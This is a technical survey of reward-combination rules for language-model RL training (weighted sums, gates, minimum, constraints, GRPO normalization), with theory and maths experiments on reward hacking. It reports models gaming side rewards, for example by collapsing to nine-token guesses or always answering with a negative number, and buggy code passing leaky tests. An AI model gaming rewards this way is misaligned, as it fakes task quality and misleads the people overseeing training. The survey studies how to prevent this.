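# Gated and Weighted-Sum Rewards Compared: The Evidence on Reward Hacking

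## How several rewards are combined, and how hacking is measured

Reward combination turns several scores for a language model's answer into the single number that training aims to increase. Developers score answers on properties such as correctness, brevity, safety and style. They usually multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results. This weighted sum (also called linear scalarization) lets a high score on one property make up for a low score on another. Other rules are designed to prevent this. A gate, for example, counts the brevity score only when the answer is correct. Researchers disagree on how much such rules reduce reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls.

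### Training on a reward

A language model begins as a program that continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how reinforcement learning then changes it. The model receives a prompt, writes an answer, and gets a number, called the reward, for the whole answer. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely and answers with low rewards less likely, and the cycle repeats over thousands of prompts. The model being trained is called the policy. Its reward can come from a program that checks a final answer or runs tests on code, from a reward model (a second neural network that predicts which answers people prefer), or from a judge model that checks an answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria.

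One reward rarely covers everything a developer wants. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, used two rewards to train small models to call external software tools, one for calling the right tool with the right values and one for keeping to the required format. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, split human preference into a dozen principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness, and trained a separate preference model for each. Often one reward, such as correctness, matters most. It is the main reward, and the rest are side rewards.

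The formal definition of reward hacking compares two policies. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average training reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J^*(\pi)$ for its average true quality. Hacking is possible when some pair of policies satisfies

$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi'),$$

so that the training reward ranks them the wrong way round. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, apply this definition to combined rewards. In their usage, hacking occurs when the policy with the highest combined reward has lower true quality than some policy with a lower combined reward. Each reward may be sound on its own. A correctness checker and a length counter can both work perfectly while their sum favours short wrong answers. A stricter neighbouring term, overoptimization, appears in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) for the regime in which more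 training reward strictly lowers true reward. Reward hacking is the wider term, since it also takes in runs where quality merely stays flat.

A summed reward is vulnerable because a model that misses the critical criterion recovers the lost reward by meeting easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on rubric rewards for medical advice and other open-ended tasks, calls this compensation. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn the same credit as a reminder to stay hydrated, though the decision takes clinical reasoning and the reminder takes almost none.

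### The combination rules

Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the rewards for one answer and $R$ the total. The weighted sum is

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n .$$

In a weighted sum, the weights set how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another, and this rate is the same at every level of every reward. The range of each reward matters as much as its weight. In the tool-calling task of Liu and colleagues, correctness runs from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so correctness has six times the range of format even in an unweighted sum.

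A hard gate makes a side reward $s$ conditional on the main reward $m$ reaching a threshold $t$:

$$R = \begin{cases} m + s & \text{if } m \ge t \\ m & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A smooth gate replaces the jump with a rising curve. One way to write it is

$$R = m + s \cdot \sigma\!\left(\frac{m-t}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1, and a small $\tau$ brings the curve close to the hard gate. Li and colleagues use a gate without a threshold, shown here for one side reward:

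$$R = m \cdot \frac{1 + \lambda s}{1 + \lambda}, \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

If the main reward $m$ is either 0 or 1, this is a hard gate, because $m = 0$ makes the total reward 0. If $m$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the gate is smooth, and the side reward's contribution grows in proportion to $m$. A smooth gate therefore lets the side reward compensate somewhat for a lower main reward. For example, a half-right answer still gains a little from being short.

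The piecewise override swaps one reward for another. Meta's developers, in *Llama 2* (2023), the report on a family of chat models, combined a safety score and a helpfulness score this way:

$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt carries a safety tag or } r_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ r_{\text{help}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9, it earns a reward of 0.14 when its safety score is 0.14 and 0.9 when its safety score is 0.16. Above the threshold, a higher safety score doesn't increase the reward.

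The minimum rule is $R = \min(r_1, \dots, r_n)$. Williams also tested a softened version,

$$R = \sum_i \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}} \, r_i ,$$

which approaches the minimum when the temperature $T$ is low and the plain average when it is high. Both versions need rewards on a common scale, or the one with the smallest numbers decides every case. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put the minimum to a different use. They took the lowest score from several reward models that all estimate the same overall preference. There the rule guards against an error in one estimator, whereas a minimum over correctness and brevity guards against failure on one goal. Evidence for the one use does not carry over automatically to the other.

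The product rule is $R = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n$, for rewards that are never negative. Williams takes the $n$-th root, the geometric mean, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. A sum can also act like a product. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) describes a sum of transformed rewards that behaves like a logical AND, because the transformation takes a logarithm and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. Rubric rewards can combine both rules. The method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts criteria into two to five groups, multiplies the yes-or-no verdicts within each group, and takes a weighted sum across the groups. Meeting one criterion therefore cannot make up for failing another in the same group, but success in one group can still offset failure in another.

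Finally, a constraint method maximizes the average main reward while holding the average side reward at or above a level $c$. The standard form is

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[m] + \lambda \, (\mathbb{E}[s] - c).$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a weight that rises while the side reward is below $c$ and shrinks once the side reward is above $c$. At any one moment, the model is training on a weighted sum. The constraint applies only to the average side reward, so several good answers can offset a bad one.

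### Four outcomes under each rule

Two yes-or-no rewards, correctness and brevity, are enough to show how the rules differ. Li and colleagues trained models under every rule in this table except the product, which is identical to the minimum when both rewards are yes-or-no.

| Rule | Neither | Brief only | Correct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum (half weight each) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
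| Weighted sum (0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Minimum or product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gate that pays half for correctness alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under the equal sum, a short wrong guess earns as much as a long correct solution. Li and colleagues prove for a simplified model that training then settles on whichever reward is easier to get. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, correct solutions earn more than wrong ones, but a short wrong guess still earns more than a long wrong answer.

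The minimum removes the reward for a short guess, but it also gives zero for a correct long answer. A model that can solve problems only at length scores zero whether it succeeds or fails, so it has no reward to learn from until it happens to produce a short correct answer. The gate gives 0.5 for a correct long answer and adds the other 0.5 if the answer is also short. Its row uses the formula of Li and colleagues with $\lambda = 1$.

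A *Llama 2*-style override gives the same rewards as the minimum here if correctness replaces safety and no prompts are tagged. A wrong answer gets its correctness score of 0, and a correct one gets only its brevity score. The constraint method has no fixed row because its weight changes during training.

### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Most experiments on combined rewards use one of two training algorithms. The first, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, the value model. The difference is called the advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced clipping to keep each update small. Once the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1, moving it further in the same direction brings no gain.

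The value model is typically about as large as the policy and uses a lot of memory. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it. The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in the original work, and rescales their rewards by the group's own mean and standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} .$$

The effect of this group normalization depends on how the rewards are combined. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two answers, each scored by the sum of two yes-or-no rewards. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although the better answer now meets both goals. By the same arithmetic, so do totals of 0 and 0.1. In a group with no correct answer, normalization therefore cancels the small weight of 0.1 on brevity, and a brief wrong answer is reinforced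 as strongly as a correct answer would be if the others were wrong. When all answers in a group earn the same total, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This is a particular risk with the minimum and the product, because they are so often zero.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to normalize each reward separately before adding them, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the case of 0 and 2. Another variant, Dr.GRPO, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Any result about "the weighted sum" is therefore specific to a particular normalization.

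Both algorithms often include a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{penalized}} = R - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} .$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The average of the logarithm over the current model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models differ. A larger $\beta$ keeps the current model closer to the starting model. Meta set $\beta$ to 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for its larger ones, and *Llama 2* reports that the penalty stabilized training and reduced reward hacking. The original form of GRPO puts the penalty in the training objective rather than in the reward.

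### Gold scores and the reward–gold gap

Detecting reward hacking requires a measure of quality that is not used in training, called a gold score. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This model labelled pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the large model's score, which first rose and later fell.

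Other studies measure hacking differently. Li and colleagues measure correctness on problems kept out of training, which shows whether the main goal suffered but cannot expose a flaw in the correctness checker itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses physician-written criteria that were kept out of training, and a different judge model from the one that supplied the training reward. This test is more independent, though it still relies on a model's judgment.

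The reward–gold gap is the change in the training reward minus the change in the gold score:

$$\text{gap} = (R_{\text{end}} - R_{\text{start}}) - (G_{\text{end}} - G_{\text{start}}).$$

The subtraction makes sense only if the scores are on comparable scales. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting model averaged zero, gave the gold score a variance of one, and recalibrated the smaller models' scores. The meaning of the total also depends on the combination rule. A rise from 0.5 to 1 under the gate means that correct answers became short, but under the equal sum it can also mean that short answers became correct. Reporting each reward alongside the total avoids this ambiguity.

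A positive gap is also weaker evidence of hacking than a falling gold score. If the training reward equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, a formula in Gao and colleagues implies that the gold score rises half as fast as the training reward. The gap then widens even while the model improves.

### What a fair comparison requires

A small gap can mean only that the model learned little. If one rule raises the training reward by 0.1 and another raises it by 1.0, the first will usually have the smaller gap and lose less quality, so it will look safer. The KL penalty is the clearest example. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* it restored quality only at a strength that almost stopped learning. The same may be true of a minimum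 or product that gives most answers zero reward. Rules should therefore be compared at equal training progress.

Training progress is hard to measure. Runs with the same number of training steps may not have progressed equally. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods, since some methods reach a much larger divergence from the starting model for the same gain. The training reward can measure progress when all runs share one, but different combination rules produce different totals. A workable method is to score saved checkpoints from every run on the same separate rewards and on the gold score, then compare runs where they have reached the same level on the main reward. The whole curve is more informative than its endpoint, because a run that stops before the gold score starts to fall shows no hacking under any rule.

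The combination rules being compared must also receive the same signals. If a new method both rewrites the criteria and changes how they are combined, either change could explain an improvement. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses this by including a version that groups the original criteria without rewording them. The starting model, data and amount of training must match too, as they do across Li and colleagues' runs.

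Uneven tuning is the easiest way to make the comparison unfair. An equally weighted sum is a weak baseline for a gate, since few developers who care most about correctness would give brevity the same weight. In a fair comparison, researchers would search over the sum's weights, choose those with the best gold score on a validation set, and put the same effort into tuning the gate's threshold or $\lambda$. Coste and colleagues did something similar in another setting when they picked the best KL penalty separately for each method.

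The last requirement is to repeat training with different random seeds, because two runs of the same recipe can produce different results. Coste and colleagues used three seeds for their main PPO comparison, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses three for each trained method in its main results, and Liu and colleagues ran the tool-calling task five times. Three runs can establish a large collapse, but they are weak evidence for a difference of one or two points.

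## What theory predicts about gates and weighted sums

### A guess against a careful solution

Training raises the average reward, so a first prediction about any combination rule comes from comparing the average rewards of two behaviours. Suppose a model can answer a maths problem in two ways. A short guess is always brief and is correct 10% of the time. A careful solution is correct 60% of the time, and in 5% of all cases it is also brief. If wrong careful solutions are always long, the outcomes have these probabilities:

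| Behaviour | Neither | Brief only | Correct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Careful solution | 0.40 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Multiplying these probabilities by the reward for each outcome gives the average reward under each rule:

| Rule | Guess | Careful solution |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Weighted sum (0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity) | 0.19 | 0.545 |
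| Minimum or product | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gate that pays half for correctness alone | 0.10 | 0.325 |

The equal sum favours the guess, as expected. The minimum gives no reward for a short wrong answer, but it still favours the guess because it rewards only answers that are both correct and short, and guesses meet both conditions twice as often. To protect the main goal, a rule must therefore reward correct answers that miss the side goal, as well as stop success on the side goal from making up for a wrong answer.

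For the weighted sum, the careful solution comes out ahead when

$$0.6\,w_m + 0.05\,w_s > 0.1\,w_m + 1.0\,w_s, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{w_s}{w_m} < \frac{0.6-0.1}{1.0-0.05} \approx 0.53 ,$$

where $w_m$ is the weight on correctness and $w_s$ the weight on brevity. The safe ratio is the gain in correctness divided by the loss in brevity, so it shrinks as problems get harder. If the careful solution is correct only 15% of the time and never brief, the limit falls to 0.05. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 0.11, then favour the guess.

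The gate also favours the guess when $\lambda$ is too large. With the gate formula of Li and colleagues, the careful solution earns $(0.6 + 0.05\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$ and the guess earns 0.10, so the careful solution leads only while $\lambda$ is below 10. As $\lambda$ grows, the gate approaches the product, which is higher for the guess. On the harder problem the limit is 0.5, so the gate in the table, which has $\lambda = 1$, gives the guess 0.10 and the careful solution 0.075. In both cases, the side reward can be much larger under the gate than under the sum before the guess leads, but $\lambda$ still needs tuning.

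### When a weighted sum ranks answers as a gate does

Let the two weights add up to one, and give the gate the same weights, so that it pays $m(w_m + w_s s)$. This is the earlier formula with $\lambda = w_s/w_m$. Subtracting the gate from the sum leaves

$$(w_m m + w_s s) - m(w_m + w_s s) = w_s\, s\,(1-m).$$

With yes-or-no rewards, the gated reward equals the weighted sum for every correct answer. The two differ only for wrong answers that meet the side goal.

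A weighted sum with several side rewards scores every correct answer above every wrong one if the main weight is larger than the side weights combined. Its ranking then matches the gate's, except that the gate gives all wrong answers the same score, while the sum still ranks them by their side rewards.

That difference can determine which behaviour earns more reward on average. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 meet the condition, but the weighted sum still gives the guess an average of 0.46 and the careful solution 0.38. A gate with the same weights cuts the guess to 0.10 and leaves the careful solution at 0.38. The condition applies to single answers, while the result of training also depends on how often each behaviour produces them.

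Rewarding side goals on wrong answers can also be useful. A model that has not yet solved a task may first need to learn to format its answer so a checker can read it. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) describes the trade-off between averaging and multiplying checks when an answer must pass several. The average separates partial solutions by how many checks they pass, while the product gives them all zero. With a gate, GRPO likewise learns nothing from prompts where no answer meets the main goal.

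### Two theorems about where training ends

Average rewards show which behaviour a rule favours, but not whether training reaches it. Li and colleagues study this in a model with one prompt, two yes-or-no rewards and three possible actions. The null action earns nothing, the side-favouring action always earns the side reward, and the main-favouring action may earn the main reward. The chances of each outcome depend on two parameters. Compatibility, $\eta$, is the chance that an answer earns both rewards, which is the same for both non-null actions. The main success rate, $\rho$, is the chance that the main-favouring action earns the main reward when it doesn't earn both.

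| Action | Neither | Side only | Main only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Side-favouring | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 | $\eta$ |
| Main-favouring | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | $\eta$ |

Theorem 1 concerns symmetric rules, which give the same total when the two rewards are swapped. The rules must also give a higher total for one success than for none, and at least as high a total for two as for one. The equal sum meets these conditions. For such rules, if $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO's average updates drive the probability of the side-favouring action to 1, even if the main-favouring action starts out far more likely.

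The proof lines up the luck of the two actions. With probability $\eta$ both earn both rewards and receive the same total. Otherwise the side-favouring action has one success for certain, and the main-favouring action has one only with probability $\rho$. A symmetric rule $f$ pays the same for either kind of single success, so the side-favouring action never earns less, and on average it earns more by

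$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\bigl[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\bigr].$$

Raising an answer's reward never lowers its GRPO advantage if the other rewards in the group stay fixed. The side-favouring action therefore has the highest average advantage at every stage of training. The null action has the lowest, and the policy eventually stops choosing it. Once only two actions remain, the one with the higher reward has a positive average advantage and the other a negative one, because advantages in a group sum to zero.

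The side-favouring action can take over late in training. Li and colleagues computed a case with $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, with starting probabilities of 0.5 for the null action, 0.45 for the main-favouring action and 0.05 for the side-favouring action. The main-favouring action gained at first because it replaced the null action. The side-favouring action then displaced it and reached a probability of 0.99 after about 10,000 updates. If true quality weights the main reward at 0.9 and the side reward at 0.1, quality rises at first and then falls towards 0.19, compared with 0.83 for a policy that always takes the main-favouring action.

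*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) independently describes the same process. A fixed sum gives different combinations of successes the same total, and the model learns the easy rewards first. Once short, well-formatted wrong answers make up most of the sampled groups, training has few correct answers to reinforce.

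Whether this endpoint counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. If true quality is a weighted sum with weights $v_m$ and $v_s$ on the main and side rewards, the main-favouring action is better only when $\rho v_m > v_s$. If the developer values brevity almost as much as correctness and the model rarely solves the task, this condition fails and the endpoint is not reward hacking.

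According to Theorem 2, the probability of the main-favouring action goes to 1 from any starting point if the gate depends on the main reward, $\lambda > 0$, $\rho > 0$ and $\eta < 1$. The proof reverses the earlier comparison because an answer that earns only the side reward now gets zero, the lowest possible total, so its advantage is never positive. When the actions don't earn both rewards, the side-favouring one always gets zero and the main-favouring one gets $1/(1+\lambda)$ with probability $\rho$.

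The theorem holds for every positive $\lambda$ because the two actions are equally likely to earn both rewards together. In the example of the guess and the careful solution, guesses are both correct and brief 10% of the time and careful solutions 5%, so the example has an upper limit on $\lambda$.

Theorem 1 does not cover the minimum, which gives no reward for a single success. In this model, both active actions have the same chance $\eta$ of a reward under the minimum, so it favors neither. The argument that Li and colleagues use for other ties implies that whichever action is more likely at the start comes to dominate. If $\eta$ is zero, no action earns a reward and the action probabilities do not change. The theorem also does not cover sums with unequal weights, for which the result depends on normalization.

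### Why small weights can fail under GRPO

Suppose one of eight answers to a hard problem is brief and wrong, and the other seven earn nothing. With a weight of $w$ on brevity, the mean reward is $w/8$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,w/8$. The brief answer's normalized advantage is

$$A = \frac{w - w/8}{\sqrt{7}\,w/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65 .$$

The weight cancels, so a brevity weight of 0.001 gives the same advantage as a weight of 1. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives an advantage of 2.47, also for any weight.) Many implementations, including the one in Yuan and colleagues, add a small constant to the standard deviation, and the weight then matters only if it is small enough to be comparable with that constant.

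A single correct answer in the group can keep a weighted sum from reinforcing a short wrong one. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, suppose a group has one long correct answer, one short wrong answer and six that fail on both counts. The correct answer gets an advantage of 2.63 and the short wrong one gets −0.08. The risk of reinforcing short wrong answers therefore lies in groups with no correct answer, which are more common on harder problems. If each of eight answers is correct with probability 0.6, fewer than one group in a thousand has no correct answer. At a probability of 0.1 the share is 43%, and at 0.02 it is 85%.

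Li and colleagues calculated how large the side weight can be relative to the main weight before their model ends at the action that favours the side reward. The values in the table apply when no answer can earn both rewards and each group has eight answers.

| Main success rate $\rho$ | Dr.GRPO, any start | GRPO, starting mostly main-favouring | GRPO, starting mostly side-favouring |
|---|---|---|---|
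| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A value of 1 means that any side weight below the main weight is safe, and 0 means that even a side-to-main ratio of 0.001 fails. On easy tasks, GRPO stays safe at higher ratios than Dr.GRPO because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. If seven answers earn the main reward and one earns only the side reward, that one gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{7}$ however close the two weights are. On hard tasks, no ratio down to 0.001 is safe at success rates of 0.45 or less from the side-favouring start, or 0.2 or less from the main-favouring one.

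Dr.GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so a small weight stays small. Its average update is proportional to the gradient of the expected reward, and the expected rewards of the two active actions differ by $(1-\eta)(\rho w_m - w_s)$. The side weight is therefore safe from any starting point when $w_s/w_m$ is below $\rho$. The equal sum is still unsafe, because its ratio of 1 is above every $\rho$ that Theorem 1 allows.

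Li and colleagues conclude that no single weight is safe for a training set that includes hard prompts, since it would have to be safe for the hardest of them. Their model can't support a conclusion that strong, because it treats each prompt as a separate policy. A language model shares its parameters across prompts, so habits learned on easy problems can carry over to hard ones. The weight needed also depends on where training starts. When one answer in ten can earn both rewards and training begins from the 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45 split above, a main weight about four times the side weight is enough even at $\rho = 0.3$. The calculation still shows that a weight can be safe in one setting and fail in another. In Li and colleagues' maths runs, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 failed in three of four settings.

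Normalization alters weights in less extreme groups too. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that when rewards are added first and normalized afterwards, the effective weight of reward $k$ is

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that reward within the group and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ that of the sum. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025), a paper on shortening a model's reasoning, points out what this means for a length penalty. Correctness varies most on problems of medium difficulty, so the penalty is unexpectedly weak there.

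Normalizing each reward before adding them, as Liu and colleagues do, preserves more of the weight. The lone brief answer then gets $0.1 \times \sqrt{7} \approx 0.26$ instead of 2.65, before a final rescaling across the whole batch. But this method also distorts the weights, because it divides each one by the reward's spread on that prompt. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of four answers that all pass a gate and have length scores between 0.61 and 0.76. Normalization stretches these small differences to a standard deviation of one, which gives length a large influence on that prompt. Theorem 1 doesn't cover separate normalization, but Li and colleagues' calculations for equal weights and $\rho = 0.9$ still end at the side-favouring action when $\eta$ is below 0.18. Above that, the outcome depends on the starting point.

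The gate is also subject to this effect. If all eight answers are correct and only one is brief, the brief one gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$ for any positive $\lambda$. A small $\lambda$ therefore does little to reduce the pressure for brevity on easy problems, though that pressure acts only among answers that already meet the main goal.

### How grouping changes the payment for each criterion

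Rubric rewards involve dozens of criteria instead of two, and often no single one is the main reward. Under a weighted sum, raising the probability of meeting criterion $i$ always pays its share of the total weight, $w_i/\sum_j w_j$, however hard the criterion is. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives what changes when all criteria in a group must hold together. If $p_i$ is the probability of meeting criterion $i$ and $g$ is its group's share of the total weight, raising $p_i$ increases the average reward at the rate

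$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{d p_i} = g \prod_{j \neq i} p_j ,$$

where the product runs over the other criteria in the same group. Each criterion now pays in proportion to the chance that the rest of its group holds. Take a group with 30% of the total weight and three equally weighted criteria: a correct triage decision, met 20% of the time, a list of warning signs, met 50% of the time, and a reminder to drink water, met 90% of the time. Under the sum, each pays at a rate of 0.10. Under grouping, the triage decision pays 0.135, the warning signs 0.054 and the reminder 0.03. Within a group, the least reliable criterion always pays the most.

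The same formula shows the drawback of gating. If a model meets each of the three criteria only 10% of the time, the reward for each is 0.003, and most sampled groups of answers contain no success to learn from. In the paper's own runs, putting the criteria in a single all-or-nothing group gave every answer the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled groups of answers. Splitting the criteria into several smaller groups gives a stronger signal but lets success in one group make up for failure in another.

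The formula assumes that the model meets each criterion independently, but this often isn't true of real answers. For example, an answer that gets the triage right will probably list the warning signs too. The formula also leaves out how hard it is to raise each probability. The paper presents this reasoning about incentives as an argument about the objective, not as a proof that training will converge.

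### Where the assumptions may fail

Many rewards are graded rather than yes-or-no. A smooth gate can then rank a worse answer above a better one, because a high side reward can make up for a lower main score. With $\lambda = 1$, a brief answer with a correctness score of 0.5 earns 0.5, while a long answer with a score of 0.9 earns 0.45. *CONCUR* (2026), a paper on training with several tasks and rewards, uses a stricter design. If the main score is below 0.5, the side reward is capped at the main score, and from 0.5 upwards it counts in full. This limits what poor answers can gain, but creates a jump in the reward at the threshold.

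Graded scores also complicate the condition on weights. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judge models that express their confidence as a continuous score. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. With one judge, this gap averaged 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria. A main criterion may therefore have a larger weight than all the side criteria combined without having more influence. Equalizing the gaps, even with correct labels, lowered the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's noise.

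The model of Li and colleagues has only three actions, and none is the answer developers want, a reliably correct and brief solution. A language model can produce countless kinds of answer, including that one. If Li and colleagues' model had such an action and the policy sampled it often enough, the equal sum would reward it more than a guess, and training might find it. Theorem 1 applies when the side goal is easy and joint success is rare for every available behaviour. These conditions fit difficult maths with a strict length limit better than they fit a formatting rule that doesn't make correct answers harder to produce.

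Both theorems replace each random update with its average and leave out clipping and the KL penalty. Li and colleagues checked the approximation by simulating 300 runs with randomly sampled groups. The runs reached the predicted outcome in a median of 2,433 updates, close to the predicted 2,416. But this check used $\rho = 1$, which is just outside the range of Theorem 1.

A larger concern is that a real run may end long before it reaches its theoretical endpoint. With $\rho = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.8$ and few side-favouring answers at the start, the takeover under a symmetric rule needs about a million updates, though these do not correspond directly to training steps. The gate is just as slow when the main goal is rarely achievable alone and most successes earn both rewards. A real run may also never sample a rare correct answer. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows in a similar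 model that GRPO cannot create a correct answer that starts with zero probability.

A gate protects the main goal only as well as the main reward measures it. Rad and colleagues analysed a single yes-or-no checker that makes mistakes. Under average GRPO dynamics, the model keeps improving as long as the checker is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, and errors only slow the improvement. If the checker is more likely to accept a wrong answer, the model gets worse.

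That reassuring result does not hold for a gate with a large side reward. If the checker accepts every correct answer and a fraction $\delta$ of wrong ones, then under the gate that gives half the reward for correctness alone, the guess from the earlier example earns $0.10 + 0.90\delta$ and the careful solution earns $0.325 + 0.20\delta$. The guess earns more once $\delta$ passes 0.32, even though the checker still separates right from wrong fairly well at that point. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the guess does not overtake the careful solution until $\delta$ reaches about 0.82 under a gate and about 0.79 under a plain weighted sum. When the checker's errors are random, the size of the side reward matters more than the choice between gate and sum.

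Real errors are seldom random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction of Rad and colleagues on programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs through. As the theory predicts, wrong answers did not become more common on average. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs, and these cases were concentrated on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance. On such a task, a gate treats the faulty program as correct and adds the side reward.

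Developers must also decide which reward to trust. Li and colleagues propose training a model briefly on each reward alone, then gating on the reward that moves the model least from its starting point. They reason that exploitable rewards pull a model towards unusual behaviour. They acknowledge that a small shift does not guarantee a sound reward, and that their method does not handle tasks with several main goals.

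## Training experiments in maths, code and tool use

The theory predicts that an equal sum will fail when the side goal is easy and correct answers are rare. Li and colleagues tested this prediction on hard maths and programming problems, where a program can check every answer. On the maths problems, they compared their gate with seven other rules and with training on correctness alone.

### Brief and negative answers in maths

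The main runs used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, two small open-weight models from Alibaba with about 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each run lasted 500 steps on hard problems from the Big-Math collection, with no KL penalty and a limit of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. The main reward was 1 for a correct final answer. One set of runs added a side reward for answers under 200 tokens, which a developer might actually use. Another set imitated a flaw in a grader by adding a side reward for any negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative on only about 5% of problems.

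Four of the competing rules are familiar: the equal sum, a weighted sum with 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the side reward, the minimum, and a constraint method. Two more keep the equal weights but change the normalization, one by using Dr.GRPO and the other by normalizing each reward separately. The last is a Pareto rule, which scores an answer by its distance from the group's best trade-offs between the two rewards. The gate used $\lambda = 1$.

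The table gives the share of 1,498 held-out problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct (pass@4).

| Rule | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brief | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weighted sum (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
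| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Constraint method | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Pareto rule | 0.151 | 0.032 | 0.203 | 0.040 |
| Equal sum with Dr.GRPO | 0.174 | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.039 |
| Separate normalization | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged nine tokens by the end of training under all seven competing rules, enough for a final answer but no working. Its answers averaged 175 tokens with the gate and 310 after training on correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward, models trained under most of the competing rules learned to give a negative answer almost every time. Models trained with the gate did so 3% to 4% of the time, the same as after training on correctness alone.

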